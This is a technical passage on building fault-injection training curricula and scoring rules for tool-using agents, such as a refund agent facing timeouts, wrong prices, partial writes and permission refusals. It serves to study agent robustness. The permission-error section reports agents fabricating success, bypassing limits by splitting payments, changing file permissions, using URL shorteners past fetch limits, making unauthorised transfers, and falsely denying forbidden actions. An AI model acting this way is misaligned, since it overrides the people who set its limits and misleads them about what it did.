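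For a tool that only reads, an exponential delay is therefore another way of setting a timeout rate, and its effect again depends on the number of calls in the task. Under a 30-second limit, one expected timeout per run requires a mean delay of 18.6 seconds for a five-call task and 7.7 seconds for a fifty-call task. In general, the mean delay that gives $f$ expected timeouts in $n$ calls under a limit $L$ is $L/\ln(n/f)$. These delays need not slow training, since the injector can draw the delay, compare it with the limit and return the timeout message at once.

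Delay also affects tools that write, because a slow `issue_payment` can still be in flight when the refund agent checks the payment record. With exponential delays averaging 10 seconds, 61 percent of timed-out payments are still in progress 5 seconds after the timeout, and 5 percent are after 30 seconds. With a mean of 20 seconds, the figures are 78 and 22 percent. Increasing the mean delay therefore makes the task gradually harder, both by causing more timeouts and by making an early check less reliable. Simulating the second effect requires a clock that advances as the agent acts and payments that complete once their delay has elapsed.

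### Persistence as the chance that a retry works

Earlier sections treated persistence as a choice between transient and permanent. It can also be a number. Let $q$ be the probability that a retry succeeds after the fault has occurred. A fault with $q = 1$ clears on the first retry and one with $q = 0$ never clears. The testbed of Kaynar and colleagues uses two points on this line, one half for timeouts and zero for permission errors. An agent that retries up to three times recovers with probability

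$$1-(1-q)^3,$$

which is 100 percent at $q = 1$, 87.5 percent at 0.5, 57.8 percent at 0.25, 27.1 percent at 0.1 and 14.3 percent at 0.05.

If a fault clears with probability $q$ before each retry, an agent that can only retry, up to three times, has recovery probability $r = 1-(1-q)^3$ in the rate formula. For a fifty-call task with a 5 percent fault rate, lowering $q$ from 1 to 0.5 cuts success from 100 to 73 percent, and lowering it to 0.25 cuts success to 34 percent. Changes in $q$ matter more on long tasks, so a developer who widens rate and persistence together should expect each to make the other harder.

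Fixing the number of failures before the tool works again has the same flaw as a fixed delay. An agent that gives up after three retries handles every outage that ends by the third retry and none that lasts longer. With a constant $q$, outages vary in length, so the retry limit no longer causes an abrupt drop in success.

### Why the permanent end is different

So far the agent has only had to retry. It can also reroute to another tool, or stop and report the problem, and for small $q$ one of these becomes the better choice. Let finishing the task be worth 1, let each retry cost $c$, and let the best alternative be worth $a$. Retrying until the tool works takes $1/q$ attempts on average, so it is worth $1 - c/q$. That beats the alternative only when

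$$q > \frac{c}{1-a}.$$

If a retry has a penalty of 0.02 and rerouting is worth 0.8, the agent should retry when $q$ is above 0.1 and reroute when it is below. A slight change in the fault around that point therefore switches the best action.

The agent doesn't know $q$ and has to infer it. Suppose half of the faults are permanent and the other half have $q = 0.5$. The chance that a fault is permanent is 67 percent after one failed retry, 80 percent after two and 89 percent after three. It is therefore sensible to retry a few times and then change plan, and Kaynar and colleagues recommend one or two retries for transient faults in their instructions to a second model that supervised their agents. If the transient half instead has $q = 0.05$, three failed retries raise the chance that the fault is permanent only from 50 to 54 percent. Within a run of ordinary length, an agent can barely tell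 such faults from permanent ones.

In their data on permanent faults, agents that repeated the failing call at most once got 45.1 percent of runs right, and agents that repeated it three or more times got 10.9 percent right. The agents that retried more may also have had harder tasks or been weaker models, so retrying didn't necessarily cause the whole gap. But it could not have helped, because no retry of a permanent fault succeeds.

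Whether the range can extend to $q = 0$ depends on the task and the scoring. Suppose an agent retries three times, then reroutes if another tool exists and stops if none does, and that rerouting works 80 percent of the time. When no other tool exists, a clean stop counts as success in the last column if the fault is permanent, but not if it would eventually clear. ToolMaze scores its linear tasks this way.

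| Chance that a retry works | Fallback available | No fallback, stopping never counts | No fallback, stopping counts if the fault is permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 97.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| 0.25 | 91.6% | 57.8% | 57.8% |
| 0.1 | 85.4% | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| 0.05 | 82.9% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| 0 | 80% | 0% | 100% |

With a fallback, success declines gently and persistence meets the conditions across the whole range. Without a fallback or credit for stopping, success also declines to the end, but the last part of the range trains nothing useful because the agent can't succeed there. In the last column, success falls to 14 percent and then jumps to 100. This breaks the second condition, because the most persistent fault is the easiest for this agent, and the third, because no step to zero is small.

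Chen, Nguyen and colleagues limit how long transient faults can last so that an agent can tell them from permanent ones. They assign each run to one of three scenarios, in which retrying can work, the agent must switch tools, or no path remains. A blocked tool stays blocked for the whole run, while a random fault can hit the same tool at most twice in a row. A third consecutive failure therefore means that the tool is blocked.

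They also had trouble scoring the impossible scenario. The benchmarks they used give no credit for stopping correctly, and they chose not to add a reward for it because it might teach the agent to give up too early. They therefore included the impossible scenario in training but left it out of their final success measurements. Training starts mostly with runs in which retrying works and moves through five phases to a mixture of all three scenarios.

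The same separation arises naturally if a developer widens $q$ on an exponential scale, like the one for cube size in the robot work. With $q = e^{-\lambda}$, equal steps in $\lambda$ multiply $q$ by equal factors. A fault that clears on the first retry has $\lambda = 0$, one with $q = 0.5$ has $\lambda = 0.69$, and one with $q = 0.1$ has $\lambda = 2.3$. A permanent fault has infinite $\lambda$, so no number of widening steps reaches it. The developer can widen $\lambda$ until retrying stops being the best response, and then has to add permanent faults as a separate fault type.

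## Fault parameters that have a degree but do not widen smoothly

A curriculum can widen rate, mean delay and the chance that a retry works in small steps over most of their range. Three other faults also vary by degree, but each has a parameter that violates at least one of the four conditions for range widening. A wrong price can be 1 percent or 400 percent off, a response can lose one character or half its text, and a batch of ten database changes can stop after any of them.

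### Wrong values can do most damage at moderate sizes

A wrong value does damage in some tasks and not in others, and its size is part of the reason. Suppose the shop pays refunds up to $100 automatically and sends larger ones to a manager, and the refund agent only has to sort the requests. If `read_order` reports the $80 lamp at $88, the agent still sorts it correctly. At $112 it doesn't. The lamp therefore tolerates an overstatement of up to 25 percent, while a $96 kettle tolerates only about 4 percent. *Tools Fail* expresses this with a threshold $\epsilon$. If $o$ is the tool's output, $o^*$ the correct output, $\hat{y}$ the agent's final answer and $s$ its score, then

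$$\text{dist}(o, o^*) > \epsilon \;\Longrightarrow\; s(\hat{y} \mid o) < s(\hat{y} \mid o^*).$$

Larger errors pass the threshold in more tasks. They are also easier to notice, since an agent that accepts $112 as the price of a lamp may well question $11,200.

Here is an illustrative model with invented numbers. Let $x$ be the size of the error as a percentage of the true value, $H(x)$ the share of tasks in which an error of that size changes the outcome, and $D(x)$ the chance that the agent notices the error and repairs it. A run fails when the error matters and the agent misses it:

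$$F(x) = H(x)\,\big(1 - D(x)\big), \qquad H(x) = \frac{x}{x+5}, \qquad D(x) = \frac{x}{x+80}.$$

So half of the tasks tolerate an error of 5 percent, and the agent catches half of the errors that are 80 percent off.

| Size of error | Error matters | Agent catches it | Runs that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 1% | 16% |
| 5% | 50% | 6% | 47% |
| 10% | 67% | 11% | 59% |
| 20% | 80% | 20% | 64% |
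| 40% | 89% | 33% | 59% |
| 80% | 94% | 50% | 47% |
| 400% | 99% | 83% | 16% |

Failures peak at an error of 20 percent and are as rare at 400 percent as at 1 percent. With constants $a$ and $b$ in place of 5 and 80, the peak is at $\sqrt{ab}$. The second condition for range widening, that success never rises as the setting increases, does not hold above the peak.

The peak also moves as the agent learns. If training improves detection so that $b$ falls from 80 to 20, the peak moves from 20 percent to 10 percent. Before training, the agent's failure rate is 59 percent on errors of 40 percent and 47 percent on errors of 5 percent. After training, the rates are 30 and 40 percent, so the order of the two sizes has reversed, which breaks the fourth condition as well.

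Some tasks have no tolerance for error. The refund agent has to pay exactly the authorised amount, so a price that is 1 percent off produces a wrong refund. In the model this means $a = 0$, and the smallest errors are the hardest. A 1 percent error in the price raises the failure rate from zero to 99 percent, and every further increase in the error makes the task easier.

### What a boundary test does with a peak

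Suppose a developer applies ADR to the size of the error, starting at zero. ADR widens the range when the agent succeeds in at least half of the boundary tests and narrows it when the agent succeeds in fewer than 30 percent.

With steps of 5 percentage points, the edge of the range moves to 5 percent, where the agent succeeds 53 percent of the time, then to 10 percent, where it succeeds 41 percent of the time, and stops there. Until the agent improves, it practises only on errors of 10 percent or less, and in the model it catches at most one in nine of those. It therefore has few successful catches to learn from, while the larger errors, which it would catch more often, stay outside the range.

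With steps of 75 points, the upper edge jumps from 0 to 75 percent, where the agent passes by succeeding in 52 percent of its runs, and then to 150 percent and beyond, where it passes more easily each time. The range soon runs from 0 to 450 percent. The agent fails more than half of its runs between about 6 and 69 percent, but the boundary test never returns to that band. With uniform sampling, only about one in seven ordinary training episodes falls there. A developer who measured progress by the upper edge would conclude that the agent can handle wrong values of almost any size.

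### Does detection really rise with the size of the error?

*Tools Fail* ran an early test with a broken calculator, using 300 equations such as $(2+3) \times 5$ and corrupting the answer by replacing a digit (25 becomes 21), inserting or removing digits (205), or flipping the sign (−25). Five models had to accept or reject each output, with 300 correct outputs mixed in. Rejections correlated closely with the number of changed characters, but not with the numerical size of the error. The kind of corruption that was easiest to detect also differed by model: flipped signs for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, wrong magnitudes for GPT-3.5 and Command-R, and a wrong last digit for Command-R+. These models are old now, but the result is a reason not to assume that an agent perceives the size of an error as a person would.

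*ClashEval* (2024) reached a different result for retrieved text given to a model. The further a wrong value was from the model's own answer, the less often the model adopted it, and this decline was steeper for better models. Models also resisted wrong values more when they had been confident of their own answer, so errors of equal size can be harder to resist on some questions than on others.

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 300 arithmetic problems and a code-execution tool whose printed results they had corrupted. Small errors multiplied or divided the true result by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and large errors by a factor between about 2 and 101. The researchers also reversed the sign in half of the problems. The models adopted the corrupted result in 35.5 percent of cases with small errors and 24.5 percent with large ones,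 even though they solved 85.3 percent of the problems without the tool.

Adoption therefore falls as errors grow, but slowly. The typical small error was about 10 percent and the typical large one about 1,000 percent. Between those sizes, detection in the illustrative model rises from 11 to 93 percent, but the share of wrong results that real agents rejected rose only from 64.5 to 75.5 percent, so for many agents failures may level off above the tolerance instead of falling steeply. The decline varied by agent. Gemini 3.7 Flash adopted 8.3 percent of small errors and 0.7 percent of large ones, a steep relative decline, while GPT-5.4 nano went only from 60.4 to 54.7 percent. Whether an error reversed the sign of the result mattered more than its size. On problems they could solve unaided, models adopted roughly half of the small errors that kept the sign, which implies that they adopted about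 one in six of those that reversed it.

Plausibility is not a single scale either. In a web-search task, Yang and colleagues replaced the right answer in the search results with one of three kinds of wrong answer. Agents adopted formerly correct or easily confused values 68.0 percent of the time, invented names or implausible numbers 36.9 percent of the time, and answers to unrelated questions, such as "11" for the name of Germany's chancellor, 12.6 percent of the time. An invented chancellor is further from the truth than a former one, but "11" is the wrong kind of answer, so nobody could have ordered the three by size before running the agents.

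A benchmark of silent errors in online retail supports the other half of the model, tolerance. In *RITE*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded runs of nine real workflows up to a chosen point, then supplied the correct value, a plausible wrong one (a silent error), or an open error. Ten models continued from there, and could get the correct value by calling the original tool again. They answered correctly in 72 to 83 percent of runs after the correct value, 51 to 56 percent after an open error, and 28 to 40 percent after a silent one. The table breaks down the silent errors. "Noticed" means the agent identified something wrong and acted on it, and the last column is the share of cases in which the wrong value would change the business outcome.

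| Silent error | Noticed | Success | Changes the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category too broad or too narrow | 9.9% | 14.0% | 100.0% |
| Neighbouring category | 12.1% | 19.9% | 95.0% |
| Number moved to a nearby range | 34.2% | 22.4% | 65.6% |
| Similar wording, different meaning | 23.1% | 30.7% | 92.5% |
| Wrong attribute of the right person or item | 26.8% | 47.9% | 94.3% |
| Similar but wrong person or item | 25.8% | 50.7% | 82.6% |

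Wrong numbers were the errors least likely to matter. In one typical case, the true average watch time was 64 seconds and the false one was 77, but the workflow asked only whether it exceeded 60, so the error did not change the answer. Agents also noticed wrong numbers more often than other errors, yet the success rate was only 22.4 percent. Part of the reason is that Zhang and colleagues wrote their questions so that an answer based on the wrong value counts as a failure, which means that a workflow's tolerance for the error cannot raise the success rate. They also moved each number only to a neighbouring range, so their results cannot show how success changes as errors grow from small to large.

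The success rate is also low because agents often notice an error without repairing it. The illustrative model leaves this out because it treats noticing and repairing as one event. Among runs in which the agent noticed an error, it succeeded 65.5 percent of the time if it called the original tool again and 38.7 percent if it did not. Some agents had the correct value but later overwrote it with a rule of their own or added claims that no tool had returned. Yang and colleagues found the same gap between noticing and repairing in the written reasoning of two Qwen models. In the arithmetic runs where these models adopted a wrong result, their reasoning mentioned a conflict at least 87.9 percent of the time and contained the correct value in about two thirds of cases. A curriculum that scores agents on noticing errors would therefore widen the fault range too early.

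There is evidence for each half of the model, but no study here varies the size of one error over a wide range and measures task success. The closest result to an observed peak comes from Zheng and colleagues, for faults in a tool's runtime feedback, such as timeouts and stale fragments. Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded on 95.8 percent of light cases, 43.1 percent of medium ones and 55.6 percent of heavy ones. The rise from medium to heavy could be chance, since it is about two standard errors and the other six models declined at every step.

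### Starting from gross errors

If failures peak in the middle, a developer can start with errors so large that the agent usually catches them, then lower the bottom of the range to include subtler ones. In the model, an agent facing errors of 400 percent succeeds 84 percent of the time. Halving the lower edge takes it through 200 and 100 percent, where the agent still passes, to 50 percent, where the agent succeeds 44 percent of the time and the edge stops. The agent catches more than a third of errors of this size, compared with one in nine in a curriculum stuck at 10 percent. If practice lowers $b$ from 80 to 20, success at 50 percent rises to 74 percent and the edge moves down again.

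Each step down to the peak makes the task harder, so the second condition holds. The developer should still widen within one kind of corruption, such as overstatements that keep the sign and the number of digits, because a "small" sign flip may otherwise be easier for the agent than a large overstatement.

The curriculum has three stopping points. One is the error size at which difficulty peaks. Smaller errors are easier because they stop mattering, and practising on them teaches little. Another is the point at which the agent has no evidence that could reveal the error. If `read_order` understates the lamp's price by one dollar, the agent can detect the error from the record of the original charge. Without that record or similar evidence, it could not detect the error however careful it was. Zhang and colleagues left outdated values out of their benchmark because their agents lacked the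 earlier or dated evidence needed to recognise them. Training on undetectable errors can only reward guessing or a general distrust of tools.

The third limit is that harder practice on subtle errors could make agents more likely to distrust correct results. They already do this sometimes. In 26.8 percent of Kraishan's fault-free trials, the judge recorded that the agent had reported a problem. In *Tools Fail*, warnings also made the smaller models reject many correct outputs. Yang and colleagues found that telling agents to compare search results with their own knowledge lowered the adoption of wrong answers from 75.4 to 67.6 percent, but also lowered accuracy on correct results from 94.2 to 90.9 percent. The curriculum therefore has to keep episodes with correct values, and the boundary test should score them too.

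It is unclear how far training can improve detection. Yang and colleagues tried several standard methods on three open-weight models. Training on examples of successful runs lowered accuracy in all three when search results were correct. Training on pairs of responses, in which the response that resisted the wrong value was marked as better, reduced adoption of wrong values in every model, but by at most 4.7 points. Reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers reduced adoption in one model and increased it in two. None of these experiments tested a curriculum that starts with gross errors and moves toward subtle ones.

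### How strongly a wrong value is signalled

A developer can keep the wrong value the same and vary how much help the agent gets in spotting it. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, built software that checks each tool result against patterns from normal runs. For example, prices are always positive, a flight number in the reply matches the one in the request, and a status comes from a known list. When a result breaks a pattern, the software leaves it in place and attaches a note, which the agent can ignore, that names the broken pattern and lists other tools the agent could use.

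The test used 80 tasks from the ToolMaze benchmark, all with silent faults and from its two harder task shapes. Across four models, the notes raised completion from 35 of 320 runs (10.9 percent) to 90 (28.1 percent), helping in 62 pairs of runs and hurting in 7.

This suggests a parameter that widens smoothly. Let $s$ be the share of wrong results that carry a note. If each note is an independent draw and each run has a single fault, average success is a mixture of the two measured rates:

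$$S(s) = 10.9\% + 17.2\% \times s.$$

Lowering $s$ from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.1 loses 1.7 percentage points a step. This turns a yes-or-no attribute in the dominance order, whether a fault is signalled or silent, into a number with no abrupt change at either end. The agent may learn to rely on the notes and trust every result without one, which regular testing at $s = 0$ would reveal.

The wording of a warning note does not provide a smooth scale. In an experiment with two DeepSeek models and 57 tasks, Panthi and Abdelfattah attached a general caution to every tool result. Agents completed 43 of 114 runs when the caution came with a list of alternative tools, 30 when it came without the list, and 29 with no caution. In a separate comparison, naming the exact pattern that a result had broken did no better than the general caution, though the experiment could only have detected differences of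 about 18 points or more. Most of the measurable help came from listing alternative tools, so the "strength" of a warning depends partly on whether the agent has a way around the fault.

Notes also matter little when the wrong value doesn't block the task. In a simulated shop, notes about an impossible order status raised completion from 6 to 20 of 50 tasks, but notes about payment totals that did not add up left it at 35 of 50. For faults like the payment totals, $s$ would not affect success, and its edge would move straight to zero.

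Automatic notes can cover only some wrong values. When a separate author wrote faults from a published list of real incidents, the software caught 25 of the 30 faults in structured values, such as a number in the wrong field, and 6 of the 27 inside plausible text. It caught none of the eight silently truncated results.

### Malformed output and the first missing character

Truncation seems to come with an obvious degree, the number of characters lost. Suppose `read_order` returns this record for the lamp:

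`{"order": 5512, "status": "paid", "price": 80}`

The effect of cutting characters from the end of a tool's output depends on how the output is processed before it reaches the agent. A strict parser, which accepts only complete JSON, rejects the record if even the closing brace is missing, while an agent without a parser reads whatever text is left.

| Characters cut | Text ends with | Strict parser | Agent reading raw text |
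|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | `"price": 80}` | Accepts | Reads $80 |
| 1 | `"price": 80` | Rejects | Probably reads $80 |
| 2 | `"price": 8` | Rejects | May read $8 |
| 3 | `"price":` | Rejects | Sees that the price is missing |
| 12 | `"paid",` | Rejects | May not know that a price existed |

A strict parser returns the same error message whether a record has lost one character or half its length, so the third condition fails for the same reason as with a fixed delay and a time limit. A developer using such a parser should widen only how often the damage occurs and leave its degree fixed.

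The raw text loses information more gradually, but a longer cut is still not always worse. In this short record, losing two characters is worse than losing three, because a wrong price is more dangerous than a missing one. Some parsers also repair broken text by closing an open brace. After the two-character cut, such a parser would give the agent a complete, valid record with a price of $8 and no sign that the price is 90 percent too low.

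Success declines more smoothly under truncation when records are longer and their layouts vary. If the one field a task needs is equally likely to be anywhere in the text, cutting a share $c$ from the end removes it with probability $c$, so success declines linearly. With three needed fields in independent positions, all three survive with probability $(1-c)^3$, which is 73 percent at a cut of 10 percent. A tool normally returns its fields in a fixed order, so success drops sharply when the cut reaches a needed field. Because order has no meaning in a JSON record, the developer can shuffle the fields in each run to make the decline gradual.

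Success can still drop abruptly when information is lost gradually. In Zheng and colleagues' tests with missing evidence, the share of answers that a human could at least partly recover fell in fairly even steps, from all of the light cases checked to 70 percent of the medium ones and 35 percent of the heavy ones. The share that any model solved did not fall as evenly, and the sharp drop described earlier came only at the heavy level.

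Dropping records is a different fault, although a developer might also call it "partial data". Suppose a tool lists a customer's five orders and the fault removes some of them. The remaining list is still valid JSON, and the text shows no damage. If the customer wants to return a lamp from one of the orders, removing $k$ of the five hides the lamp with probability $k/5$, so difficulty rises in even steps. If the customer asks how much they have spent in total, removing one order already makes the answer wrong. If the reply includes a count of the customer's orders, one missing order is as easy to detect as four, because the agent compares the count with the length of the list in either case. The number of dropped records is therefore a usable parameter for lookups but not for totals.

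### Partial writes: many outcomes and a hump

A write that makes $n$ changes and fails partway can leave any subset of them in place, so it has $2^n$ possible outcomes. The ledger update in the refund task makes two entries and has four outcomes: neither, only the cash entry, only the refund entry, or both. If the refund also had to adjust a stock count and a tax record, there would be 16.

Inclusion is the only order built into these outcomes. One outcome is further along than another if it contains all the same changes and at least one more, so "cash entry only" and "stock count only" have no order. For four changes, inclusion ranks 65 of the 120 pairs, as it does for the fault profiles with four attributes, because both consist of four yes-or-no entries. For ten changes, it ranks only about 11 percent of the pairs.

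Counting the completed changes, $k$, gives a number at the price of treating all subsets of the same size as equal. The simplification is sound when a service applies changes in a fixed order and stops, because then there are only $n+1$ outcomes. An agent that knows the order can also find the stopping point quickly, with at most four checks for ten changes. But $k$ does not measure difficulty. To restore a consistent state, the agent can undo the $k$ completed changes or finish the other $n-k$, so the cheaper repair takes

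$$\min(k,\; n-k)$$

steps. For four changes:

| Changes applied | To undo | To finish | Cheaper repair | Duplicates if the agent resends everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Repair takes the most steps when $k$ is in the middle of its range, so a curriculum that widens $k$ from zero would have the same problem as one that widens the size of a wrong price. Li's sandbox, in which a batch times out after its first half, is exactly at the peak. The peak depends on being able to undo changes, which isn't possible for an email or, often, a payment. If nothing can be undone, the repair takes $n-k$ steps and gets easier as more of the write completes.

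One remedy is to count missing changes instead, starting with one and stopping at half. Another is to leave half of the changes undone and increase $n$, so that the repair grows with the batch. Both assume that the agent knows something went wrong. When the tool reports success, one missing entry out of ten may be harder to notice than five, so silent partial writes might have to start with half of the changes missing.

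### When everything worked except the confirmation

The last row of the partial-write table is the lost confirmation that can make the refund agent pay a customer twice. The first and last rows both have a repair cost of zero and can produce the same error message, but the agent should resend the request in the first case and do nothing in the last. An agent that always resends therefore does worst at $k = n$, where it duplicates every change, and one that never resends does worst at $k = 0$, where no changes are made.

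Mansoor and colleagues measured how often this goes wrong. Their simulated tools had four kinds of fault: timeouts after the service had received a request, changes that took time to become visible, partial writes, and conflicts with other users' changes. At the low, medium and high fault levels, the probability of a timeout was 5, 20 and 35 percent and that of a partial write was 3, 10 and 15 percent. The other two faults rose as well. In one task the agent had to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message. In the other it had to update an invoice, create a matching record and mark it as recorded. Every run used Gemini Flash-Lite, with either the baseline that retries without checking or the wrapper that checks first. Each combination of task, fault level and method ran 25 times, for 300 runs in all.

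| Task | Fault level | Success, baseline | Success, wrapper | Runs with duplicates, baseline | Runs with duplicates, wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Customer | Medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Customer | High | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice | Low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Invoice | Medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| Invoice | High | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

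Duplicates rise steadily with the fault level, but the three levels set only how often partial writes occur, not how many changes each one loses. The rise is therefore evidence about the rate of faults rather than their degree. The samples are also small. By Mansoor and colleagues' own figures, the reduction in duplicates narrowly misses the usual 5 percent threshold at the low and medium levels of the customer task, although they describe it as significant in every setting.

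A separate run on the customer task at the medium level compared three approaches. The baseline succeeded about 58 percent of the time, checking without retrying 80 percent, and checking and then retrying 72 percent. The baseline had scored 84 percent on the same task and level in the main experiment. Mansoor and colleagues attribute this difference to a different configuration, which means that only comparisons within one run are safe. Even after a check, a retry can go wrong, because the check may read an outdated state and report that a completed change is missing.

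The invoice task is the most important one for curriculum design. At the high fault level, the baseline reached the required final state in 96 percent of runs but wrote something twice in 76 percent. A boundary test that scored only the final state would keep widening the range despite the duplicates. If a run with a duplicate counted as a failure, the baseline could pass at most 24 percent of the tests, and the edge of the range would stop or move back.

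## Permission errors and other faults with no degree

The size of a price error is a number, so a curriculum can widen its range, though awkwardly. A permanent 403 from `issue_payment` has no such number to increase. It also shouldn't be treated as an extreme timeout whose retries never work, because the two faults require different responses. The refund agent should check and try again after a timeout, but after a refusal it should stop, ask someone with the authority to pay, or report that the money has not gone out.

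### Why a refusal is not a stronger timeout

The case against putting them on one scale has three premises.

1. Range widening compares success rates, and treats a pass at the edge as evidence about everything inside the range.
2. This only works if success means the same thing all along the scale, so that more of one skill takes the agent further out.
3. Between a timeout and a refusal, the behaviour that counts as success changes.

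If all three hold, passing on refusals is no evidence that the agent can handle timeouts, or the reverse.

The second premise is the easiest to doubt, because a developer could define success for every fault as "the agent responded correctly". Even with that shared definition, which fault is harder can depend on the agent. Consider two crude agents, one that retries up to three times and never reports a problem, and one that reports a problem at the first error. If each retry of a timeout works half the time, the first agent recovers from 87.5 percent of timeouts and the second from none. On a refusal with no other way to pay, the first agent scores zero and the second 100 percent. Refusals are therefore harder than timeouts for the first agent and easier for the second, and training could turn either agent into the other.

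### If success means finishing the task

Suppose the developer counts only completed refunds, and the range widens at 50 percent success and narrows below 30, as before. The shop has one payment service, so no honest agent can complete a refund that the service refuses. If 40 percent of the tests contain such a refusal, a flawless agent scores 60 percent, and any agent must succeed on 83 percent of the remaining tests to widen the range. If 75 percent contain one, even a flawless agent scores 25 percent, and the range narrows.

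Under this score, an agent that tells the customer the truth also gets the same zero as one that falsely says the $80 is on its way. Kaynar and colleagues tested four agents in 2,100 runs with faults in their testbed, RetryRealistic. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4 got similar shares right, 62.9 and 67.6 percent, but Haiku fabricated an answer in 19.0 percent of runs and DeepSeek-V4 in 5.5 percent.

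The rank of permission errors also depends on the scoring rule. The table shows success, in percent, for the same RetryRealistic runs under three scoring rules.

| Fault | Only a correct answer counts | An honest failure also counts | An honest failure counts only after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission error | 6.6 | 84.7 | 84.7 |
| Failed login | 33.3 | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| Partial data | 39.5 | 61.7 | 39.5 |
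| Network error | 58.3 | 86.1 | 58.3 |
| Timeout | 60.0 | 85.3 | 60.0 |

Permission errors are the hardest of the nine fault types under the first rule, the third hardest under the second, and the second easiest under the third, although the agents behaved identically in all three columns. The last two columns are somewhat generous because Kaynar and colleagues also counted a run with no answer as an honest failure.

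### If a forbidden workaround counts

Suppose the agent's account is only allowed to send payments of up to $50. The service refuses the $80 refund, so the agent sends two payments of $40. The customer has the right amount, the ledger balances and the email is accurate, so a check of the final state passes. The curriculum then widens the fault range to include more refusals, which the agent gets past by breaking the same rule. Reinforcement learning would also reward this habit.

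When DeepSeek-V4 was allowed to change a file's access rights, it went from failing most permission errors to passing most of them. That one sandbox setting would turn a narrowing fault range into a widening one, with no change in the agent's weights. Kaynar and colleagues call changing the access rights "self-remediation" and count it as correct recovery, which is reasonable in a sandbox where nobody had a reason to lock the file. On a company's server, the same command could overrule the person who locked it, and a check of the agent's answer would give the same score.

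Agents sometimes work around restrictions and missing checks. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on whether they hold back when a task should not go ahead. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 posted unauthorised $500 transfers after acknowledging that the tool for verifying them was missing. Three models tried to send $5 million and failed only because the simulated account held too little money. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action, two of which were ways around a restriction. In one, Claude reached data that required a token or a fee. In the other, it used URL-shortening services to get past limits in its fetch tool.

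### Solvability

Both problems come from not asking whether the agent still has a legitimate way to finish. Call a task $t$ with fault $x$ solvable if some permitted route to the goal remains. With $P(t)$ as the set of call sequences that the rules allow,

$$\text{solvable}(t, x) \iff \exists\, \sigma \in P(t) \text{ such that } \sigma \text{ reaches the goal of } t \text{ under } x.$$

Solvability depends on both the task and the fault. The refused refund is unsolvable in a shop with one payment service, but becomes solvable if the shop has a second service that the agent may use. Splitting the payment doesn't make it solvable, because that sequence is outside $P(t)$. AgentNoiseBench already requires its noise to leave each task solvable.

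Liu and colleagues treat a tool failure as a reason to stop only if every path to the goal requires the failed tool and there is no safe workaround. For example, if a tool for forwarding email breaks but the agent can read the message and resend it with another tool, the agent should do that.

Proving that a task is solvable is easier than proving that it isn't. A scripted solution that reaches the goal by permitted steps with the fault switched on shows that the task is solvable, but a failed script doesn't show the opposite, because another route may still exist. Liu and colleagues ran a reference plan for each task that agents should complete. For the versions where agents should stop, they had a language model from a different company search for counterexamples. Three people then checked a sample of 100 pairs and rated between 94 and 98 percent of them well designed.

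RetryRealistic shows why a check is needed for each fault. Every task was designed with an alternative recovery path, yet agents rarely overcame a permission error. The paths may be hard to find, or a locked file may block some of them, for example because both routes read the same file. If the paths were open, the honest failures were mostly agents giving up too early, and the two columns that credit those failures overstate how well the agents did.

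### Removing unsolvable faults or scoring the fallback

One remedy is to train only on solvable faults. Success then means finishing by a permitted route on every run, and the agent can't earn reward by giving up. However, the agent never practises stopping. It may even learn that every refusal has a way around it, which is dangerous for an agent with access to payments.

Getting better at finishing tasks doesn't seem to make models better at stopping when they should. AgentAbstain has 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair share a sandbox and differ by one controlled change to the instruction, tools or data, so that the agent should finish one and decline the other. On average, models passed 80.6 percent of the tasks they should finish and 59.1 percent of those they should decline. Within a model, passing one task in a pair was almost unrelated to passing the other (average correlation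 −0.10). Newer models in the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families got better at finishing and worse at declining, while newer Claude and Gemini models improved at declining. AgentAbstain tested models that were already trained, so the results don't show what a curriculum of solvable faults would do, but they give little reason to expect that it would also teach models when to stop.

The other remedy is to score the correct response for each fault type. The instructions that Kaynar and colleagues gave their supervising model could serve as a first draft of the scoring rules:

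- After a transient fault, retry once or twice, then switch tools or report.
- After a permanent refusal, don't retry. Use another permitted source or report honestly.
- After "not found", look up the correct name and don't invent the contents.
- After malformed or partial data, retry once, then treat the data as unavailable.

The agent would then earn reward for a truthful report when no permitted route remains, and nothing for a fabricated success or a forbidden workaround. Agents already show some good behaviour that training can reinforce from the start. When Kaynar and colleagues added a short instruction to report unavailable data and never invent it, fabrication fell from 15 to 6 percent on permission errors and from 13 to 7 percent on failed logins. On partial data it rose from 38 to 40 percent, probably because agents can't report a problem they haven't noticed.

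Rewarding correct stops could teach the agent to stop at every error, so Bench2Robust does not reward them. Liu and colleagues' pairs avoid this problem if the developer counts a pair as passed only when the agent finishes the solvable version and stops on the other. An agent that always stops then scores zero, as does one that always continues. An agent that acts at random passes at most a quarter of pairs. The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5 percent.

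Scoring whether an agent stopped also requires more than checking its final message. For tasks that change something, Liu and colleagues inspect the log for forbidden calls and have a language model judge whether the agent declined. Either check alone would miss cases. In 2.6 percent of the runs where agents should have declined, the agent took the forbidden action but claimed it hadn't. In another 17.8 percent, it held back without saying so, which in the refund task would leave the customer waiting for money that isn't coming.

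Scoring by fault type is the better remedy for any agent that will encounter real refusals. Whether the task is still solvable also matters, because it determines whether the agent should find another route or stop. However, the developer can no longer compare a score on refusals with a score on timeouts, so each needs its own test and thresholds.

### Do refusals have anything to count?

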